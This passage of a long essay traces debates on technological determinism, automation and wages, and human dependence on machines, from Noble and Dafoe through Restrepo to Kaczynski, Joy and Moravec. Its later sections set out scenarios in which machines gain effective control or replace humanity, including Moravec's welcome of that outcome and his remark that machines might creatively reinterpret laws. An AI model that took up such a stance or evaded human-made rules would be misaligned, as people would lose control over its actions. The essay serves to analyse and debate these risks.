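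Because the Air Force cared more about performance than price, manufacturers had no reason to design a cheap machine. The Air Force also pushed the industry to adopt one programming language, APT, which could direct a tool along five axes but needed large computers and expert programmers. Staff at several aircraft firms preferred their own simpler languages, but their managers overruled them, since the Air Force reimbursed the firms' costs and added a profit. Noble argues that the push for APT held back simpler languages for a decade and put the technology out of reach of most small workshops.

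The choice also suited managers who wanted more control over their workers. In Noble's view, managers preferred numerical control partly for this reason, since record-playback left them dependent on machinists. A sociologist who surveyed the larger factories in the late 1960s found that planning and control had moved from the shop floor to the office.

This is good evidence against Ellul's claim that the most efficient method is chosen automatically. Firms spending their own money did not choose numerical control, and the Air Force had to create a market for it. The evidence that managers rejected record-playback to weaken labour is less conclusive. The early recording systems had technical faults, and a tape can only repeat a cut that someone can make by hand. The aircraft parts Parsons started from were extremely difficult to make that way.

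Record-playback would not necessarily have protected machinists either. The factory kept the tape, and once it had a good recording, it needed the machinist only for new parts. Kurt Vonnegut, then a publicist at General Electric, saw the recording lathe and put it in his novel *Player Piano* (1952), where a tape of one expert machinist's movements replaces him and many others.

### What Noble's critics said

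Noble expanded the case into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984), which had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble*. Two of the objections appeared in the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, who ran a tool company in Michigan, wrote that the aerospace bureaucracies Noble had studied accounted for fewer than 10% of installed machines. Most were in small workshops, where he thought numerical control had made work more skilled. The journalist James Fallows admired the history but thought Noble overstated how far automation oppresses and deskills workers.

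Kuttner had a business interest in the machines, but he was right that the technology had changed. Computers had become cheap enough to build into the machines, so a machinist could write programs at the machine. Small firms could then afford technology that had once needed Air Force money.

Fallows's objection fits the book better than the 1979 essay. In the essay, Noble says that a design's effects are never automatic and depend on the relative strength of the people involved. At a weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which had a strong union, he found machinists editing the programs themselves. So the same type of machine could leave machinists with more or less authority.

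Digital control spread through metalworking almost everywhere, and might well have done so eventually without the Air Force. But its spread did not determine whether machine operators or office staff would write and correct the programs.

### Dafoe's reconciliation

The political scientist Allan Dafoe concluded in *On Technological Determinism* that by 2015 scholars mostly used the term "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's claims. He had reviewed 60 works on the subject, the 20 that Google Scholar ranked highest in each of three leading journals. But he thought the label covered a useful family of claims, which differ on how far technology develops by itself and how strongly it shapes society.

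Ellul's claims are extreme on both counts. Winner's are more moderate, since people still steer the systems he describes, though badly. In the historian Thomas Hughes's theory of "technological momentum", technology becomes harder to shape as it ages. People can shape a young electricity network fairly easily, but not an old one with millions of customers. Pinch and Bijker think technology has very little independence at any age.

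Dafoe argues that determinists and their critics can both be right because they study different scales. A historian reading the minutes of a meeting can see people choosing between designs. Someone comparing many societies over centuries can see that those that chose less powerful technologies often lost wars or markets, or copied their rivals to avoid losing. Military and economic competition thus narrows the range of societies that remain, even if every decision was a real choice. Heilbroner had attributed technology's apparent force to markets, and Dafoe adds military competition as a cause.

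Both views can fit the same history. Suppose 100 states refuse a technology, and each year competition forces 2% of the remaining holdouts to adopt it. After ten years, about 82 still refuse, and a historian of that decade would reasonably conclude that states can refuse. After 200 years, only about two are left. But if the pressure stopped in year ten, the 82 could go on refusing indefinitely.

The theory therefore predicts that societies will converge where rivalry is strong, mainly in things that affect wealth and military power. Where rivalry is weak, they should be able to differ for a long time, as Tokugawa Japan did when it restricted guns. The United States likewise stopped sending people to the Moon after winning the race. Even the machine-tool case fits fairly well, because the money came from an air force preparing for a possible war with the Soviet Union.

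Nuclear weapons fit the theory less well, since alliances explain only some of the cases in which states with dangerous rivals have gone without a bomb they could have built. As with the Mechanize thesis, a fair test would have to set its terms in advance, by measuring how intense the rivalry was before looking at what each state did. The theory would be doubtful if closely matched rivals often kept very different technologies for generations without harm to the states with the weaker ones, or if isolated societies converged just as fast as competing ones.

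### Competition over AI

Dafoe later applied this idea to AI. In a 2018 research agenda for AI governance, he warned that competition could force companies and states to sacrifice things they value in order to keep up, which he called value erosion. Hendrycks's argument about natural selection is similar, but in his argument AI systems compete as well as the companies and states that use them.

The founders of Mechanize say that humanity will automate all work whatever anyone chooses, which is a stronger claim than Dafoe's theory supports. In his theory, the outcome depends on competition continuing and on full automation giving an advantage. An agreement that removed the competition, or a run of costly failures by automated firms, would change it. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits either view, because a delay of weeks is not evidence of what companies will do over decades.

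Like Noble, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson stress choice. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that companies and governments could direct AI towards making workers more productive instead of replacing them. Dotson (2015), citing both Winner and Dafoe, studies how people come to think that certain technologies are unavoidable. He extends the criticism of determinism to "permissionless innovation", the doctrine that inventors should not need approval before releasing something new.

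Dafoe's mechanism is difficult to apply to AI mainly because only a few companies and states are at the frontier. Selection among hundreds of societies over centuries can produce a regular pattern even when individual leaders behave unpredictably. With a handful of competitors and perhaps a few years, much depends on what particular people decide. Fear of falling behind can also drive change faster than selection does. But a small group can more easily reach an agreement and check whether its members are keeping it.

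## From 1965: whether human work keeps its value beside machines

Even if competition pushes companies to automate everything they can, people may still have valuable work to do. This matters for human agency because workers can bargain by threatening to withhold work that others need. Herbert Simon, an American AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, was confident that human work would keep its value. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do, but he expected people to still have jobs and rising wages.

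### Simon's case for optimism

One of Simon's arguments was comparative advantage, which David Ricardo had made famous in 1817 with an example about trade. In Portugal, a unit of wine took 80 workers one year to make, and a unit of cloth took 90. In England, the wine took 120 workers and the cloth 100. Portugal was better at making both, but its 80 wine workers could have made only about 0.9 units of cloth instead, while England's 120 could have made 1.2. The two countries could therefore have more of both goods if Portugal made wine and England made cloth.

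Simon applied this idea to people and machines in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, and he reprinted the essay in the book. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, traces Simon's whole picture of the future workplace to this idea. The idea helps predict which jobs people will do, but not how much those jobs will pay.

For wages Simon had a separate argument, which the economist Joshua Gans explains in Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019). When competition has removed any extra profit, the cost of making one unit of goods equals its price, here set at 1:

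w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

Here w is the wage, a is the labour needed per unit, r is the interest rate and b is the capital needed per unit. Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and interest is 10%. Capital costs 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for labour, so the wage is 0.9. An invention then cuts the labour needed to 0.2 but raises the capital needed to 0.7. Firms adopt it because it lowers their costs from 1 to 0.95 at the old wage. If interest stays at 10%, competition for workers raises the wage to 1.15. But if firms' demand for capital raises interest to 20%, the wage falls to 0.8.

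Simon thought that technology could lower wages only through this kind of capital shortage. The economist Ben Moll replied to Gans that the result failed when he and two colleagues assumed that the supply of capital responds less freely. For AI, a more important assumption is that every method of production needs some labour. If a is zero, the wage drops out of the equation, so the equation no longer gives a reason to expect wages to rise.

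Robert Heilbroner, who had praised Simon's optimism about the near future, thought automation would eventually cause unemployment or a glut of goods. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, Simon replied that unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid technical progress. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have jobs. He added that he was concerned with his own generation and his children's, while Heilbroner was worrying about a much more distant future. Simon's evidence was good for that period, but it came from an economy in which machines still needed much human help.

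### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, another Nobel prize-winning economist, rejected this kind of optimism, though he did not name Simon. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) pointed out that the grain harvested per horse rose steadily while tractors were replacing horses. By the usual measure, horses were becoming more productive, although farmers had less reason to keep them. Similarly, handling a million long-distance calls took several thousand telephone operators around 1949 and a few dozen thirty years later. Rising output per worker is therefore poor evidence that employers will keep needing workers.

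In a longer passage, which Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, Leontief called it a mistake to assume that workers who lose jobs in one industry must be able to find them in another. He compared this to assuming that horses no longer needed for transport and farming could always have done something else. Lower wages could postpone the change, he wrote, just as smaller oat rations could for horses.

The history of horses also shows the risk of relying on long trends. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Labor in the Second Machine Age* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. An observer in 1900 could have cited those sixty years of data as evidence that machines created work for horses. Then engines became small enough for cars and tractors, and by 1960 only three million horses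 remained.

Some economists answer that comparative advantage makes such an outcome impossible for people. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who wrote in 2015 that it is "nonsensical" to imagine machines with a comparative advantage in every activity. This is true by definition, since if machines give up less than people do to perform one task, they give up more to perform another. But a farm horse in 1950 also had a comparative advantage in something, and its owner sold it anyway because its work was worth less than its feed.

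People differ from horses in more useful ways. Brynjolfsson and McAfee stress that people want the company of other people, which should preserve some jobs. Leontief stressed that people can reason and vote, and he expected political action to protect them where the market would not. He noted that the American manufacturing week had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s and then stopped falling. He wanted governments to shorten it further and support workers' incomes, so that everyone would share the remaining work.

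### What comparative advantage guarantees

Suppose an AI system can produce 100 financial analyses or hold 20 counselling sessions in an hour, while a person can produce one analysis or hold one session. The AI is more productive at both, but it gives up five analyses for each session it holds, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in counselling. If the person trades a session for three analyses, both sides gain. The AI's owner gives up three analyses for a session instead of five, and the person gets three analyses for an hour's work that would otherwise have produced one.

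The AI's cost limits what the person can charge. The AI can hold a session in a twentieth of an hour, so customers who think its sessions are just as good will pay a person at most a twentieth of the cost of an AI hour. If an AI hour costs as much as 100 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy, the person can earn at most the price of 5 kWh an hour. If better chips and software reduce the cost of an AI hour to that of 1 kWh, the person can earn at most the price of 0.05 kWh an hour.

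The lower wage still buys five analyses, because analyses have become cheaper at the same rate. Measured in things that AI makes, the person is no worse off. But the wage now buys a hundredth as much energy, and far less of anything else that has not become cheaper, such as land. The wage for an eight-hour day used to buy up to 40 kWh and now buys 0.4 kWh, but an adult's daily food contains nearly 3 kWh. The person still has a comparative advantage and still gains from trade, but cannot earn enough to eat.

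Wages need not fall that far. Many people might pay extra for a human counsellor. AI hours could also be so scarce that customers bid their price far above the cost of running the machines, which would raise the limit on human wages too. People can also have income from shares, land or the state. Comparative advantage guarantees only that some trade benefits both sides, and everything else depends on prices.

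### New tasks for old

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo put the older optimism into a formal model in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), in which the economy consists of tasks. If people do 60 of 100 tasks and machines take over ten, people are left with 50. Wages can rise or fall, because the economy also becomes more productive, which increases demand for the work people still do. Workers' share of total income falls either way. If inventors then replace ten of the machines' tasks with ten new ones that people do better, people are back to 60.

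The model also has a self-correcting mechanism. Automation makes labour cheaper relative to machines, so inventors gain less from automating further tasks and more from creating new tasks for people. In the long run the two kinds of invention can balance, and workers then keep a stable share of income.

The model's key assumption is that people start with a comparative advantage in new tasks. That was reasonable for most past inventions, since somebody had to work out how to do a job before anyone could build a machine for it. The assumption is less obviously true for AI systems that can learn new work as quickly as people can. Even in the model, machines end up doing everything if capital becomes cheap enough.

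In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) question whether new jobs involve new tasks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task a person can.) They break jobs down into very small "atomistic" tasks. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, did not exist as a job a few years ago, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing a draft, reading the result and trying again, all of which people did before. If machines can already do every small task, they can do a new job as soon as someone invents it.

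### When wages rise and when they collapse

In Korinek and Suh's model, production is divided into small tasks. All of them are required, and doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Wages depend on whether the work left to people is still in short supply.

In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of capital and one unit of labour. When machines can do 80% of tasks, each automated task gets 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 units of capital, while each human task gets only 1 / 0.2 = 5 units of labour. Human work is the bottleneck, so it pays well. When machines can do ten-elevenths of tasks, or about 91%, each task of either kind gets 11 units. Labour is no longer scarce, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital. Wages rise steeply until about 83% of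 tasks are automated and then fall by about 85% from that peak, even though people still do some tasks that machines cannot. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

However, automation also makes investment more profitable, and new capital makes labour scarce again. Wages depend on a race between the two. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
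|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year but never reaches zero | They rise indefinitely, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some remain very hard to automate | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

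The outcome depends on whether some human tasks will always be too complex for machines. If so, and if automation is not too fast, wages can rise forever. With the numbers Korinek and Suh use, the share of tasks left to people could shrink by almost 18% a year without stopping long-run wage growth. If machines can eventually do every task, no amount of saving or investment prevents wages from collapsing.

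Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add an input such as land or minerals that nobody can produce more of, and give it a tenth of the economy's income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual. The shortage prevents investment from keeping up with automation. But if AI also speeds up research, it can raise wages along with everything else.

People could also decide to keep some work for themselves. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing after full automation became possible. Governments could slow automation as well, which would help workers but sacrifice a growing amount of output. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize think technologies that fully replace human labor will eventually prevail, so they would expect competition to weaken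 both kinds of restraint.

### Wages when AI can do everything that growth needs

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which need not. He suggests that bottleneck work might include energy, food, science, logistics and decision-making, and that supplementary work might include hospitality, crafts, literature and judicial work.

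He concludes that AI will eventually take part in all bottleneck work. The number of people is roughly fixed while computing power grows, so any bottleneck work left to people alone would hold back the whole economy. At some point it becomes worthwhile to use computers there too, even if people are comparatively good at it, so Ricardo's argument doesn't imply that some bottleneck work will be left to people. Supplementary work can stay with people because no other work depends on it.

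Output then depends on the sum of human work and computing power instead of their product. If people supply one unit out of 1,000, losing half the workers reduces output by 0.05%, whereas the same loss would halve output if labour and machines were multiplied and the machines stayed the same.

The value of a worker's labor in this economy is the computing power it saves. Restrepo shows that wages cannot rise above the cost of the computing needed to replicate the work, which is the same limit the counsellor faced. The limit also applies to supplementary jobs, since companies would automate them if wages rose above it. As computing power grows, workers' share of income approaches zero, though their wages do not.

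That end point may be very distant. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. If replicating someone's work takes as much computing as their brain does, replicating the work of all eight billion people would take at least 80,000 times the computing power the world has now. He also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second. Human work would then be worth less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total.

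Restrepo nonetheless argues that workers as a group cannot lose. Some of them could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. Since a competitive market already uses everyone where they add the most, total wages in the AI economy must be at least as high. This result is compatible with the collapse that Korinek and Suh predict because the two use different baselines. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing power. Korinek and Suh start with workers who already have plenty of capital to work with and earn about 1.4 units each. After full automation they earn 0.5, the same as they would earn in that model with no capital. Workers can therefore be no worse off than they would be without machines and still earn almost two-thirds less than they do today.

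Restrepo's guarantee also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce things. A zone without AI would need land and energy, and the owners of AI might outbid it for both. He acknowledges this but thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help produce more energy and make more land usable. Even if he is right, the guarantee covers only workers' combined income. Some workers could lose most of their income while others gained, especially if new software automated their work suddenly instead of gradually as computing became cheaper.

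### From chess to hospital cases

These models treat a person and a machine mostly as alternatives, but a person may also improve a machine's performance. Chess was long the favourite example. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with strong machines. Kasparov concluded that working well with computers could matter more than skill at chess.

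Chess programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s a human partner added little or nothing to the best of them in ordinary play. People disagree about exactly when this happened, but it was within about twenty years of Deep Blue's victory. Professional players did not disappear, however. Spectators and sponsors still pay for people to play, even though a phone can find better moves. So chess supports both the idea that partnership is temporary and the idea of nostalgic jobs, though at most a few hundred players make a good living from tournaments.

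Chess is unusually easy for machines because the rules are fixed and the result is clear. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered a much wider range of work, but it is now mainly useful as history because the experiments dated from 2020 to 2023. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people working without AI, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The teams fell short mostly in making decisions, and their results were more promising in creating things such as text and images.

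Later experiments with language models also gave mixed results. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, and pairs with AI were the most likely to produce the very best ideas. A company could use these findings to justify either giving every team AI or halving the team.

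In two medical studies, language models did better alone than when people used them. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual references, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the second group. In a study of 1,298 members of the British public, first released in 2025, Bean and colleagues found that language models could identify relevant conditions in about 95% of medical scenarios when given the full description. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, partly because they left out important details. They did no better than people without the models.

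All these models are now out of date, and written cases are much tidier than real patients. People still add a great deal to most ordinary work, as Epoch AI's trial showed. But the experiments suggest that a human partner can stop contributing well before anyone stops using human partners. Employers may keep a partner who adds nothing to accuracy because customers want a person to talk to or the law requires someone to be responsible.

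### Jobs and pay in 2026

So far, AI has not caused mass unemployment. The clearest changes are in hiring. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) presents an August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who study American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the change came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them.

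Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. It was flat or rising, especially among experienced staff, where they use AI more to assist workers. This fits the distinction between substitution and augmentation well. In the same research, young people lost ground in work that depends on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on knowledge from practice. If this is right, employers may be removing the way people gain the practical knowledge that AI still lacks.

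AI may not have caused this. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the trends began before AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses national survey data and finds no spike in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. The two findings could both be true, since a graduate who can't get a software job may take one in a shop. French data look similar. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment at firms that use AI intensively is not clearly different from that at other firms.

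The evidence on pay conflicts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find most of the change in jobs and little in base pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) instead find slower real wage growth in exposed occupations after 2023, mostly among low earners, and no effect on employment. They work for the investment firm Apollo and compare only broad occupations, so their result needs confirming, but it is a reason not to assume that AI will affect jobs before wages.

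The labour share, the portion of output that goes to workers as pay, has fallen to a record low in the United States. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), after staying between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. Most of the fall happened before companies had generative AI, so it does not confirm Restrepo's model. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that the share had been mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that the economist Gregory Daco likewise thinks recent productivity gains predate AI.

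Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far and that AI had even added some jobs. He thought much depended on whether AI became a cheap commodity, which small businesses could use to grow, or made a few companies' owners very rich. The 2026 data do not show which of the models is right. Business as usual and the early years of a slow collapse would look much the same, because wages rise at first in both.

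### Whether a wage gives people a say

Earning a wage is different from having a say in decisions. Most British factory workers in 1860 earned wages but could not vote, while British pensioners today can vote without earning wages. Workers have power as workers because others would suffer if they stopped. A strike by telephone operators in 1949 could have cut off most long-distance calls. By 1979 automatic switchboards did most of the operators' work. The remaining operators might still have earned good wages, but they had much less power to disrupt the network.

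Restrepo makes a similar point at the end of his paper. If half of all workers stopped today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI, "we would not be missed". People might earn more than they do now, in pleasant jobs in hotels and theatres, while computers did the bottleneck work. Decision-making is one of his examples of such work. Under his assumptions, then, the economy could automate the decisions that matter most to growth and leave people well paid for work that nothing important depends on. (Governments might also listen less to people whose taxes they no longer needed.)

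Leontief hoped that people would protect themselves through votes and institutions, and he admired West Germany, where workers elected half the board members of large companies. This gives employees a say even if they are easy to replace, but only if the company has enough of them. German law gives workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of most companies with more than 2,000 employees, although the chair, whom shareholders can choose, has the deciding vote in a tie. Workers get a third of the seats in companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees, and usually none in smaller ones. Leontief also described a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and needed fewer than 50 workers per shift. A German company that owned only that smelter would not have had to give its workers any board seats.

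## From 1971: Kaczynski, Moravec and Joy on dependence and replacement

Workers lose bargaining power when nobody depends on their work, but people could lose control of machines by depending on them too heavily to switch them off. Writers who make this argument usually take for granted that (a) engineers build machines that can replace human judgment and (b) people let them decide. The dispute is over (c), whether people could still take the decisions back. People could lose control this way without anyone seizing power or intending to give it up.

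The best-known version comes from Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) reports that he died in a federal prison in June 2023. His murders neither support nor refute the argument. Butler, Wiener and Good had made parts of it before him, and others have made it since.

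### From an essay to a manifesto

In *Progress versus Liberty*, Kaczynski (1971) argued, seven years before his first bomb, that scientific progress would inevitably destroy individual liberty. By "inevitably" he meant that people could perhaps imagine a society in which freedom and unrestricted technology coexist, but nobody knew how to create one. This is a claim about what people knew in 1971, and a new idea or institution could make it false. Kaczynski himself suggested that legislators could prevent the loss of liberty by cutting off research funding.

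In Kaczynski's account, conveniences that are optional at first gradually become compulsory. For example, a few parents might use genetic engineering to spare their children a disease. Once most children were healthier and cleverer as a result, the remaining parents would feel obliged to follow, and eventually the law would make them. The teachers, police officers and scientists in his account are not enemies of freedom; they do their jobs well and have the approval of their colleagues. Kaczynski cited Ellul in support, and UnHerd reports that the Cambridge scholar Sean Fleming also traces Kaczynski's ideas to the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman.

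Kaczynski wrote little about computers in the essay. He repeated a forecast by Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, that computers far more intelligent than people would exist within fifteen years. He expected officials, scientists and business leaders to control them and ordinary people to have no access. The date was wrong, and so was the point about access, since anyone with a phone can now use an advanced AI model. But a few companies decide how these models work.

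By 1995 he had added the possibility that nobody would control the machines. Two American newspapers printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), after he threatened more killings. In it he argued that people would neither hand over power on purpose nor lose it in a revolt. They would drift into dependence:

1. Machines' decisions bring better results than people's, so people let machines make more of them.
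2. Society grows more complex, until people are no longer capable of making the decisions that keep it running.
3. By then people rely on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

At that stage, he wrote, the machines would be in effective control. Delegation would have turned into a handover without anyone choosing the moment.

The manifesto also describes a future in which people keep control of the machines. Most people would control only their own machines, such as a car or a personal computer, while a tiny elite ran the large systems. Kaczynski conceded that elites were nothing new, but this one would have better techniques for controlling the masses and no need for their work. A ruthless elite might exterminate them, and a humane one might use propaganda or other methods to reduce the birth rate until they died out. A soft-hearted elite would keep everyone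 healthy, supply them with hobbies and "treat" anyone who became dissatisfied, and people would live like domestic animals.

The point about work is the most convincing part of Kaczynski's argument, and Restrepo later made a similar remark, that workers in an automated economy would not be missed. It is less clear that the elite would stay in charge. Rulers who relied on machines to run their factories and watch the population would depend on them as much as anyone, so if dependence leads to loss of control, they would lose control too. Rule by an elite might then be a stage on the way to rule by machines. Kaczynski also leaves out more ordinary possibilities, such as voters controlling a government that controls the machines.

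### Joy and the case for giving up research

The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage about dependence and the elite in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and named Kaczynski as its author only on the next page. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read it in a partial preprint. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, which *Wired* published in April 2000, Joy called the bombings murderous and criminally insane, but admitted that he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

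Joy brought the dependence argument to a large audience, but his own main fear was that the products of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single engineered germ can become billions. Individuals with the right knowledge could then do damage that had once required a state. This fear concerns accidents and malice, and it could be justified even if people never came to depend on machines for decisions.

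Joy also asked Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, about Kurzweil's idea that people would merge with robots. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He was probably right, but this is little comfort to anyone who takes the dependence argument seriously, because people would drift into dependence on machines by getting used to each change.

Joy proposed "relinquishment", or limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which he called a "shining example". It was a poor choice, because the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme, as Russia admitted in 1992. Joy did recognise that compliance would be harder to check for technologies with large commercial markets, because companies would have to open their work to inspectors.

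### Moravec's "mind children"

Joy found further support for Kaczynski in the work of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that humanity's "own artificial progeny" would take its place, a prospect he welcomed. People already stored much of their culture outside their bodies, in libraries and computers. Once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves, he argued, culture would pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would be "out of a job". According to a Social Science Research Council description of the book, he forecast that machines would equal people within forty years, or by about 2028.

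Moravec did not regard the replacement of humans by machines as a tragedy. *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's (1989) *New Yorker* review, takes its title from one of Moravec's remarks about himself. In an interview quoted by Elon University, Moravec said robots would be a continuation of humanity, and would no more mean its extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. He also thought people might join the machines. In his scenario, a robot surgeon would copy a conscious patient's brain into a computer layer by layer, and would let the patient test each copy before it removed the tissue.

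Moravec based his dates on an estimate of the brain's computing power. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) estimated that matching the human retina would take a billion calculations a second, and that matching a whole brain would take about ten thousand times as many, or 10^13. Computers were improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected robots to reason like people between 2030 and 2040. Restrepo's range for the brain, 10^16 to 10^18, is 1,000 to 100,000 times higher. At Moravec's rate of improvement, the difference would add 20 to 33 years if hardware were the only obstacle.

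Moravec was too optimistic about robots. He expected general-purpose machines in factories, offices and eventually some homes between 2000 and 2010, but machines learned to prove theorems and write software before they could reliably tidy a house. He had already explained why this might happen. He argued that evolution had refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning for perhaps less than 100,000, so people are much worse at reasoning than they think.

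Moravec's 1994 talk, given a year before the manifesto appeared, also contains an answer to the dependence argument. Robot companies would produce nearly everything, and governments would tax them and pay everyone a pension by gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Moravec called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". Robots would have no vote. Voters would write laws directly into the companies' software, split up companies that grew too large, and require law-abiding companies to act together against any that broke the rules.

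People would therefore depend on machines completely and still govern them. This could work as long as voters understood what the companies were doing and could close one without starving. But Moravec admitted that the machines might find "creative interpretations of the laws". People would need to notice and correct these, which might be difficult for voters who had never worked.

Moravec sounded less reassuring in a later book, *Robot*, which Joy quotes. He wrote that when the Isthmus of Panama joined the Americas, mammals from the north took only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all the southern marsupials. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would do the same to people by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until nobody could afford to live. He thought taxes and regulation might protect people, "perhaps for a long while". The economic point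 is sound, and the counsellor faced the same problem when an hour's wage bought less and less energy. The biological comparison is weaker, because many of South America's large marsupial predators seem to have died out before their northern rivals arrived, and about a hundred species of opossum still live there.

Whether replacement would be bad is a question about values, which Moravec's forecasts cannot settle. Leithauser complained that Moravec gave little space to the psychological and moral costs, and suggested that people who made themselves immortal might no longer be people. Moravec's comparison of machines to children is also too simple. Parents spend years passing on what they care about, and in most countries they keep their vote after they retire. Machines could inherit all of humanity's knowledge but none of its values. Some AI researchers still support Moravec's position.

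### Kaczynski's theory of competing systems

In *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), Kaczynski tried to explain why nobody could steer technology even if most people wanted to. He called anything that tends to preserve and spread itself, such as a company, state or political movement, a "self-propagating system". In the short term, he argued, systems that take an immediate advantage beat those that hold back for the sake of the future. Slow transport and communication once limited their reach, but now a few compete across the entire planet. Kaczynski concluded that they would keep competing until they had destroyed the conditions for complex life.

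This argument resembles Hendrycks's about natural selection among AI systems, except that the competitors are mainly organisations, which would keep competing even if machines replaced their human managers. *The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen, 2019) gives one of Kaczynski's examples, in which a group that restricts itself to renewable energy leaves more fossil fuel for its rivals. The example is less convincing now that solar power is cheap, but the reasoning applies to any restraint that does a group more harm than good.

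However, if a few global systems hold most of the power, nobody can predict their behaviour from a general law about survivors. Applying Dafoe's theory to AI has the same problem.

Kaczynski also argued that no society can foresee its own behaviour for long, because small causes can have enormous effects, and that people cannot control what they cannot foresee. Moen largely agrees, noting that nobody could have known that the printing press would trigger the Reformation. But control often requires much less foresight than Kaczynski supposed. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, because it measures the temperature and corrects it.

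Governments did something similar with chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Nobody foresaw in the 1930s that they would damage the ozone layer. Chemists warned of the danger in 1974, governments agreed on limits in 1987 and later on a ban, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Governments acted in time because the damage was measurable and reversible, and because manufacturers could develop substitutes. A technology that did irreversible harm before anyone measured it would be much harder to control, which was Wiener's point about speed.

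### Replies to Joy and Kaczynski

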